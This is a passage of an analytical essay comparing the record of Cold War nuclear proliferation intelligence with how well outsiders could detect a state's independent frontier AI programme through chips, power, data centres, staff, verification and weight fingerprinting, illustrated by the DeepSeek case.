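The evidence that the agencies learned is still weaker than the evidence that their forecasts improved. Forecasts for the 1958 targets started out so poor that they had more room to improve than the others. Those countries' governments had also had two or three more years to make up their minds, which could have made them easier to predict. Miller's best answer is that the agencies' reasoning improved too. He compared what they wrote about West Germany and Japan with later histories and found that they were mostly right for the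 right reasons, though they gave too much weight to treaty limits in Germany and to public opposition in Japan.

If the agencies did learn to stop overpredicting, it is hard to explain why the recommendations from the post-mortem on India's 1974 test had little effect. Overprediction may have been easier to correct, because the people who drafted the estimates had only to change their own assumptions, whereas catching a secret test required several agencies to change what they collected and who was responsible for it.

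### India and Argentina as seen from three capitals

In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Alexander Bollfrass of ETH Zurich compared American, British and West German assessments of two countries from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only complete assessments that an intelligence service or government body had produced for senior decision-makers, which ruled out most day-to-day reporting. He then rated each one as accurate, too high or too low, based on what historians now know. His method allows for more nuance than Miller's rule, but another reader might reach different verdicts.

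Like India, Argentina refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and defended its right to peaceful nuclear explosions, but it probably never meant to build a bomb. Its most suspicious project was a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which it began in secret in 1978 and announced in November 1983. British analysts wrote in 1979 that they had no evidence of a weapons programme. They did not know about the plant, but Bollfrass considers their conclusion fair. The CIA wrote in 1985 that the United States had known of the plant since 1981, but earlier American assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after satellites photographed it, and that his hosts had camouflaged everything.

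Bollfrass found that clear overestimates were a minority, contrary to the common suspicion that intelligence agencies habitually exaggerate. Overestimates were more likely when analysts thought a country was in an arms race. In the 1960s, British and American analysts overestimated how quickly India would follow China. The same belief later led them to underestimate India, because they expected it to build weapons only in response to a new Chinese or Pakistani threat. India exploded a device without one. The agencies overestimated Argentina mainly because it resisted outside controls, not because it had a rival in Brazil.

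Countries' attitudes to treaties were informative, with one serious exception. Analysts correctly inferred from India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it wanted to keep its options open. But they assumed that India would honour its existing promises to its suppliers, even though Indian officials had said openly that they saw no conflict between those promises and an underground explosion. British analysts did consider that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they deleted this judgement before sending the assessment to their intelligence partners, who included Canada.

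More information helped analysts describe a country's nuclear capabilities, but it did not reliably help them judge its intentions. West Germany collected far less intelligence than the United States, but its companies had supplied Argentina's first power reactor, and German analysts knew the programme's capabilities well. They also avoided firm predictions, which gave them little chance to be wrong. A 1985 West German assessment of Argentina's nuclear work did not mention the country's enrichment plant, which Argentina had announced nearly two years earlier.

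### Studies that find a worse record

In *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount assessed American intelligence by country instead of by statement. They examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated a programme more often than it had underestimated one or got it right. They attributed this mainly to the influence of policy on analysis. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, by 2010 Montgomery put the number of overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea.

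Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion in his wider research on the Cold War, which he summarised for the website Good Authority. He calculated that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He also wrote that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries thought to have tried to build a bomb, so their sample leaves out the many correct judgements that a country was not trying. They also gave each country one verdict, so one alarming period could outweigh years of sound estimates. Counting every estimate gives more weight to quiet years, when "no weapons programme" was an easy and correct answer. Bollfrass's ratio of underestimates to overestimates still conflicts with theirs, because both ratios concern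 how far countries had got.

The verdict on an intelligence claim can change within months, as it did with North Korea. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a large enrichment programme, and noted that the claim had appeared as relations worsened. Soon afterwards, Hecker's visit to the centrifuge hall showed that the programme existed. The timing of the American claim does not prove that policy distorted the analysis, since alarming information can also harden policy.

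Froscher, a retired CIA analyst, reviewed several cases in the Nonproliferation Review (2006) to judge whether intelligence had helped stop proliferation. They included the Soviet Union, China, India, Iraq, Libya and A. Q. Khan's network for selling centrifuge technology. He called the record mixed, and counted cases as successes when concrete and timely information helped governments act. Failures often occurred when analysts lacked information specific enough to overturn a mistaken assumption. This fits both the American belief in a Chinese plutonium reactor and the Canadian belief that India would give some sign before a test. Froscher did not calculate a success rate, and his cases could not have provided one because he chose them for what they could teach.

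### Right about intentions, wrong about dates

A forecaster can score well in Miller's study and still fail to warn of a test, because most of the judgements he scored concern whether a country would want nuclear weapons over about ten years. An analyst who correctly said in 1961 that China was determined to have the bomb would be right whether it tested in 1963 or 1969. The sample excludes the mistaken special estimate of August 1964, which dealt with China alone.

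In Miller's data, judgements that named a more specific period than the usual ten years were correct about 34 percentage points less often, after he allowed for differences between the countries. Forecasting the date of a first test requires even more precision.

The forecast that mattered most for India, made in August 1972, gave "roughly even" odds. It would not have fitted Miller's rule, which requires odds above or below 50 per cent. It also falls between the general surveys of the 1960s and that of August 1974, in which Miller found 89 per cent of the judgements correct.

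Tests are also rare, which makes it easy to score well by never expecting one. Suppose an analyst had said every January from 1965 to 1974 that there was a 10 per cent chance of an Indian test that year. His Brier score would have been 0.09, better than the agencies' average in the 1960s, but he would have given no warning in 1974. A useful forecaster would have raised the odds before the test, and a Brier score alone does not show whether a forecaster did so.

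Bollfrass distinguishes strategic warning that a country is heading for a weapon from tactical warning of a particular test. He thinks strategic warning is the fairer measure of American intelligence on North Korea, since analysts had warned for decades that the country would one day be able to reach the American mainland with a missile. That standard is reasonable for officials planning years ahead, but less so for those who needed to know in September 2006 whether North Korea would test within weeks.

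The record looks much worse if forecasts are judged on whether they got the date right. American agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, a master's thesis, classes the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean tests as failed predictions. Under Miller's rule, a 1946 forecast that the Soviet Union would seek a bomb within ten years would have counted as correct.

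### Vague wording, few countries and secret files

The 54 vague statements that Miller excluded were 21 per cent of the total. Counting them all as wrong would have lowered the share of correct judgements from 78 to 62 per cent, but that would be too harsh, since "might" is sometimes an honest description of what analysts know. Still, these statements gave decision-makers little help. Vague statements made up a slightly smaller share in the 1960s than in the 1950s, so vaguer writing does not explain why the scores rose.

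The 199 judgements also provide less evidence than 199 independent ones would. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of them, and India and China for another 33. Once analysts understood that West Germany preferred to rely on its allies, they could be right about it in every later estimate. Single judgements on countries such as Albania and Denmark were also easy to get right.

Scholars can disagree about whether a single forecast was right. Bollfrass points out that the Indian arsenal described in the American estimate of October 1964 did not appear for another two decades. The National Security Archive published the same document in 2012 under a heading containing the words "Predicts India's Bomb".

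These scholars could use only the estimates that governments had released. The National Security Archive praised the CIA for becoming more open about its proliferation estimates but did not address the motives for its choices. Secrecy could bias the results in either direction, because an agency may prefer to release its successes, while journalists and historians are more likely to ask for documents about its failures. Miller found only two later declassified proliferation estimates, from 1982 and 1985, and left them out because they looked five years ahead instead of ten.

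Forecasts may not have stayed as accurate as they were in the 1960s, either. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) tested 31 factors that earlier scholars had linked to countries' decisions to seek the bomb, such as those in Miller's comparisons, and found that few improved predictions. Kaplow noted in 2024 that most such research assumes the causes of proliferation have not changed since 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain. North Korea is not in Miller's sample, and the agreed American estimates of its programme before 2006 remain mostly secret, so nobody outside government can check their accuracy the same way.

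## What an independent frontier AI programme would leave for outsiders to see

A state that left a joint AI laboratory to start its own frontier programme would take home its researchers and what they had learned about methods. It might also take a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

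No shared international laboratory for frontier AI exists. The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments share. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discussed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, but found that policymakers had shown little interest in it. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, urged "middle powers" to pool their resources because they lack the computing power to build rival frontier models. Evidence on the visibility of AI work therefore comes from companies and from China, not from any state that has left a partnership.

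A departure would give the remaining members two advantages that American analysts did not have with India. They would know when to start looking, because withdrawal is hard to hide from partners. They would also know which people had left, what methods they had used and how much computing those methods needed. But a state might leave over money or a political quarrel and build nothing, so the remaining members could not tell its intentions from its departure alone.

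### What counts as detection

An underground nuclear test sends seismic waves into other countries, whereas a finished AI model is a computer file that its owner can use for months without telling anyone. There is also no agreed line between a frontier model and an ordinary one. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark.

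The lack of a clear line matters most to people who want governments to act on what they see. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superhuman AI, objected that the red lines for such threats were unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

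Outsiders would want to know whether the state had enough chips, whether it was using them to train a frontier model, and whether the model worked. Satellite photographs and customs records can help them estimate the supply of chips, but show little about what the chips are doing. To judge the model, outsiders would need a spy, a leaked copy or a public release. Chips are the nearest equivalent of fissile material, since they are expensive and slow to acquire. Unlike plutonium, they have many ordinary uses, and a training run does not use them up.

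A government that wants warning could define detection as correctly concluding, before a model is finished, that a state is training it with about as much computing as the largest runs elsewhere. This is closer to foreseeing that a country will build a bomb than to predicting the day of its test. The definition excludes a state that reaches the frontier with far less computing than everyone else.

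### How many chips and how much power

Training compute is the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that specialised chips perform to train a model. To finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips must together perform about 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the run needs about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts.

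Readers can check most of these figures against *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It explains how Epoch estimates the size of data centres, which it measures in H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. The example assumes that each chip achieves a fifth of that peak. Chips never reach their peak in training, partly because they have to wait for data from one another, but if they achieved 40 per cent of it, the run would need half as many chips.

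The power figure is slightly low for these chips. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI generally multiplies that by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, then adds 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and losses, which gives 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would pass 1,000 megawatts in 2026 and have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s, which is about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

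| Case | Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip and 1.4 kW | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| Same run, with Epoch's allowances for power | 290,000 | 420–490 MW |
| Same run, on the newest chips | 290,000 | about 200 MW |
| Chips reach 40 per cent of peak | 146,000 | 205 MW |
| Run lasts 300 days | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| Same result two years later, if methods improve twofold a year | 72,000 | 100 MW |
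| Same result two years later, if methods improve threefold a year | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Same result two years later, if methods improve fivefold a year | 12,000 | 16 MW |

The largest changes come from better methods, which keep reducing the compute needed for the same performance. A common but uncertain estimate is that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state that waited two years could match the original result with a ninth of the chips.

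By then, though, the result would no longer be at the frontier. The largest data centre had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and Epoch forecast 1.4 million for 2026. Based on the trend in late 2025, Epoch thought the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million, nearly nine times as many as the example. A state that wants to match the best system therefore needs more chips each year, while one content to match the best system from two years earlier needs fewer. The first state would be much easier to detect, but the second could still be dangerous if the older system was capable enough to cause harm.

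### Chips that nobody can place

Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so an outsider can start by counting what they have sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to a company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million untraced. That is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, and more than three times what the example needs. The untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, but counting sales cannot confirm this.

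Smuggling into China is the best-studied case of chips that governments lost track of. The United States has banned sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the smuggled total in two ways. The first started from alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

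Epoch then discounted these allegations for error and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch allowed for 10 to 80 per cent and took 25 as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even the low end of its estimate equals the 290,000 chips in the example. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a leaver would need to gather a similar number for one project.

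The evidence also tends to arrive late. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, but by then a government can no longer stop them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS (2025) calculated that the sellers' stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though it called the data patchy. Official trade figures gave another clue, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* published in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

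Most countries can buy AI chips legally, so a state leaving a joint laboratory might not need smugglers. Its purchases would appear in company accounts and customs records, but would look like any other country's investment in AI. It might also keep any of the laboratory's chips it had hosted on its soil, or rent chips abroad, and estimates of smuggling cover neither. Counting chips will not get easier. The computing power of those sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 290,000 H100-equivalents make up a smaller share of the world's stock each year.

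### Buildings, cooling and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. The 400 megawatts in the example is about as much heat as two of the cooling towers that the CIA's analyst counted near Tomsk could remove. Epoch uses much the same method as he did. It searches satellite pictures for large buildings with cooling units around them or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these, but seldom all three. Epoch then counts the cooling units and their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove.

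At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit that gave the flow of cooling water implied almost the same figure. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. It can make large errors when it misidentifies equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

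Finding a site is harder than measuring it, and the search usually starts with written sources. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, Epoch searched pictures of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Construction permits also help, since American developers need permission to install diesel generators, which pollute the air. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with pictures of sites in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

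Epoch estimated from public sources that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 6 November 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often public and companies like to advertise. The same group would find less in a country that publishes no permits and censors its press. A government also has spies, intercepted messages and better satellites, so it should find more, but nobody outside government can say how much.

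Epoch is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power, and buildings whose cooling is not visible from above. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. The run in the table that needs 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts would fit on a site below 100 megawatts, and its cooling might also be hidden from above.

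Building a new data centre gives outsiders useful notice. The sites Epoch tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 megawatts. A 400-megawatt site would probably take less, but its cost, about $12 billion at Epoch's rate of $30 billion for 1,000 megawatts, would be hard to leave out of a national budget. A state that repurposes existing data centres gives no such notice. Photographs of Lop Nur left almost no doubt about who was using the site, but even in the United States Epoch often cannot tell who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent space from other firms under secret contracts.

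### People and papers

The joint laboratory would have a staff list, so the remaining members could see whether researchers from the departing state had taken ordinary jobs or dropped out of sight. Pinajian noticed a similar absence at Bombay in 1973, but either absence could have an innocent explanation.

AI researchers often leave large organisations to start new laboratories, which often publish little. Investors put a combined $23 billion into 29 research laboratories founded over two years, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. A group of experts who raised a lot of money and then said nothing would therefore not stand out. A sudden silence from people who had published regularly would be more informative, especially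 if a whole team stopped at once, but the joint laboratory's secrecy rules might already have stopped them from publishing years before they left.

People would still be the best source on what the chips were doing. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap for everyone and fills analysts' information with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate, so human sources may also become harder to run. Former colleagues in the joint laboratory would at least know whom to approach, but they would risk relying too much on a friend's opinion, as Gray did with Sethna.

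### What inspectors could check, and what a leaver could refuse

Several groups of researchers have worked out how states could verify an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing, whether in hidden data centres or in large collections of chips spread over many places. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, a category that easily includes the example.

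They propose six methods that could work separately:

- security features inside the chips, which would log what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could evade the first three methods until research on them makes substantial progress. The other three need much less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The paper treats satellite pictures as a supplement to these methods because they are less robust on their own.

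The first three methods also need the cooperation of the state that owns the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten checks by the access they require, from little or none to the suspected country's permission or special rules about its hardware. A state that had left the joint laboratory could refuse every check that required permission, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors in 2002. The other members might treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, which Baker and colleagues note happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But that inference holds only if the state had a duty to cooperate, and a state that leaves lawfully might not have one.

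Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with sites that a country has not declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), their own information is limited, so they rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably have to do the same, so agencies' skill at spotting hidden programmes would matter even under a treaty.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in the data centres and build another that they all trust to process sensitive data. The report is less hopeful about some other kinds of AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International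 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, which is reasonable if those states believe the prize is large enough.

### Why outsiders might notice

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a bid for dominance to be "easily observed by satellite", because it would need enormous data centres, and thought that rivals would also spy on it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja added that such data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground. They also described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable foreign intelligence service could learn much of what was happening inside.

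The evidence on data centres suggests that large sites are hard to hide. If a small research group using commercial pictures can find nearly half the world's AI computing, several governments looking for a new 400-megawatt site would probably find it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) goes further, arguing that a frontier-scale data centre cannot be hidden because it uses too much power and takes up too much space. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious. It says that concealing even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but does not rule it out.

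A country that broke away from its partners would probably be easier to detect than one starting from nothing. Its former partners would know which methods it had and could calculate how many chips it needed. The Americans got a similar calculation wrong at Baotou and Lanzhou. The former partners could also watch for the equipment those methods require. Each kind of evidence might be weak on its own, but it would be hard to explain away a state buying 290,000 chips, expanding a power supply and recalling a hundred researchers in the same year.

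### Why they might not

All of that assumes that each training run takes place in one large building, but developers are moving away from this. They have already trained several frontier models on chips in more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which expects the trend to make large runs harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents, and that newer methods need about a hundredth of the usual connection speed between chips. In the most sceptical view it describes, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade.

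Models of 10 billion parameters are far smaller than frontier models. Spreading a training run across sites also does not reduce the total chips and power it needs. Epoch could miss ten sites of 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts each, but the state would still have to buy 290,000 chips and generate 400 megawatts. It would probably need somewhat more of both, because distant chips work together less efficiently. Dispersal therefore hides a programme better from satellites than from people who count chips.

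Stolen or copied weights are a bigger problem for the visibility argument. If the leaver takes the joint laboratory's best model, it has a frontier system on the day it leaves, because the 10²⁷ FLOP of training has already been done. It would need chips only to run the model and improve it. If improving it took a tenth of the original compute, the leaver would need 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts for 100 days, which many ordinary data centres could supply. The advantage would fade as others trained larger models, and the leaver would eventually need a visible programme to keep up. By then it would have had a frontier system for a year or more.

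Outsiders may also watch the wrong things. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that new algorithms and better use of data can matter as much as chips and buildings, and cited the surprise caused by the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also expected the work to be spread over many laboratories and progress to come in sudden spurts, possibly too quick for spies to report. A government that saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service might wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead, and might attack. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold in a rival's progress before the rival crossed it.

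Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race for superhuman AI dangerous, whether or not states adopt their plan. They added that most forecasts expect the final stage, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors, to last months to years, which would leave time to respond. This is a fair defence of deterrence, but it does not make the programme easier to detect. The stage they most want to deter would happen inside data centres that might look no different from the outside, and they rely on agreed inspections and better verification to reveal it.

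A programme's visibility would also depend on which state left. The European Union has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times. Epoch has published estimates of the world total at the end of 2025 ranging from about 15 million to 22 million H100-equivalents, so the EU's share would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million. The 290,000 chips in the example would take up between a quarter and two-fifths of that, and European companies would notice the shortage. Epoch estimates that China had about 2 million, so the same run would use about a seventh of its capacity. In the United States, which has roughly 75 per cent of the world's capacity, the run would use between 2 and 3 per cent of the national total.

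## How well outsiders have tracked unannounced AI progress

No state has yet left a joint AI laboratory, so the closest evidence is how well outsiders have tracked companies that disclose only part of their work. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models alarmed investors in January 2025.

### What DeepSeek had published before the shock

DeepSeek had hidden very little. It released its first model in November 2023 and about half a dozen more over the next year, according to Azizi Search's *DeepSeek LLM*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that in January 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on "mixture of experts", a design that splits a model into specialised parts to make training cheaper. On 20 November 2024 it released a preview of its reasoning model, R1. *Reasoning Revealed* reported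 that the preview performed about as well as OpenAI's equivalent, o1-preview. DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 was built on, in December, and the full R1 on 20 January 2025.

Some people had noticed DeepSeek before the shock. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* discussed the translation on 31 December 2024, so it was available weeks before the shock. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in late January that V3 "should have made people take notice a month ago" and that his own company had. He was writing with hindsight and about a competitor, but a rival laboratory had probably read the papers.

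Investors reacted to R1 a week after its release. On Monday 27 January the Nasdaq fell 3 per cent (Lim 2025, *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*), and Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record, according to TechSpot. Lim described DeepSeek as "little-known" until recently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

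DeepSeek's case resembles India's in 1974, since specialists knew about the capability but few decision-makers were paying attention. But India hid its preparations, while anyone could download DeepSeek's models. Even this public information did not serve as a warning, because it did not reach the people who would have acted on it. Outsiders would have much less evidence about a state that kept its work secret.

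The cost surprised people more than the quality, which the November preview had already shown. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost $5.576 million. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of his essay. DeepSeek's figure is several times lower, a large saving but not an absurd one if methods improve about threefold a year.

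American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1964, when they thought the Lanzhou plant was too small to make weapons-grade uranium. Investors who thought a good model required an enormous cluster reasoned the same way. The former partners of a departing state could repeat the error if they estimated its needs from the methods it had when it left.

### The dispute over chips and costs

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the price of renting chips for one training run. At $2 an hour per chip, the rate DeepSeek assumed, it pays for 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying hardware. *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Those totals could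 be consistent with the $5.576 million, which covers only one run.

The main disagreement is about how many chips DeepSeek had and whether it obtained any of them illegally. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many H20s. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for China, but the United States had banned sales of the H100 there. The Low Down's *Why Big Techs didn't use the DeepSeek approach* counted only older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and said that none of DeepSeek's purchases broke the rules.

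| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chips in V3's final run | 2,048 H800s |
| The Low Down | Chips DeepSeek owned | About 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s |
| SemiAnalysis | Chips it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that funds it | About 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus H20s on order |
| SemiAnalysis, as reported by TechSpot | All chips of the same generation, called Hopper | About 50,000 |

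SemiAnalysis used its own model of the chip market to estimate how many chips DeepSeek had, while The Low Down used public information. Neither produced invoices or an inventory, and only DeepSeek could count the chips.

The size of a training run matters more for detection than the size of the chip stock. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/250 of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. It would have drawn roughly 3 megawatts, far too little for a satellite search to pick out.

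### Evidence in the published weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a way of identifying chips from a model's weights. He concluded that six models released since April by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*).

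The method uses random numbers left over from the start of training. Software first fills the model with these numbers, which a formula generates from a single starting value called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on chips with different numbers of cores. Hopper chips have 132 cores and Blackwells have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. Training then changes nearly all the numbers, but a few rows survive, such as those for characters that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving rows, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

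The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that, for the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows and an H100 reproduced none. So many exact matches cannot be a coincidence. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The open questions are what else could have produced the pattern and what follows from it. A specially configured AMD chip could imitate the layout, but DePue ruled that out for the smaller V4 model and thought it very unlikely for the others.

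The result was the reverse for V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a Blackwell could not. That fits DeepSeek's account that it used H800s, but H100s leave the same pattern. The weights therefore do not show whether DeepSeek used banned H100s, which was disputed in 2025 and is still unresolved.

The evidence has limits even for the newer models. DeepSeek could have set the starting values on Blackwells and trained on other chips, although it is hard to see why. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located". Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in data centres in Malaysia, which appears to be legal, according to Tom's Hardware. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named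 them, and by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The closest nuclear equivalent is the dust from China's first test, which identified the bomb material but not where China had got it. DePue's evidence likewise identifies the chip but not whether DeepSeek smuggled or rented it. But DeepSeek chose to publish its weights, whereas China could not keep the dust from a tower explosion out of the air. The Americans analysed the dust within about two weeks, whereas DePue published his findings seven months after V4 came out. Now that the method is public, a developer could overwrite the unused rows before releasing a model, much as India hid its preparations better in 1998 after the Americans protested in 1995.

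DePue also estimated that the larger V4 was trained on about 3,000 Blackwells and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on about 4,500, each for two to three months, but he said he was not confident in these figures. At 2 or 3 kilowatts per chip, each run would have drawn between 6 and 14 megawatts. The estimates cover only the final training, and DePue thought the laboratories had probably spent billions of dollars on restricted chips in total. At his price of $70,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 14,000.

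### The official who was right about the chips

An unnamed senior American official had said much the same about V4 in February. In a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that DeepSeek would remove the technical traces. The report said the release might come "as soon as next week", but DeepSeek released V4 in April.

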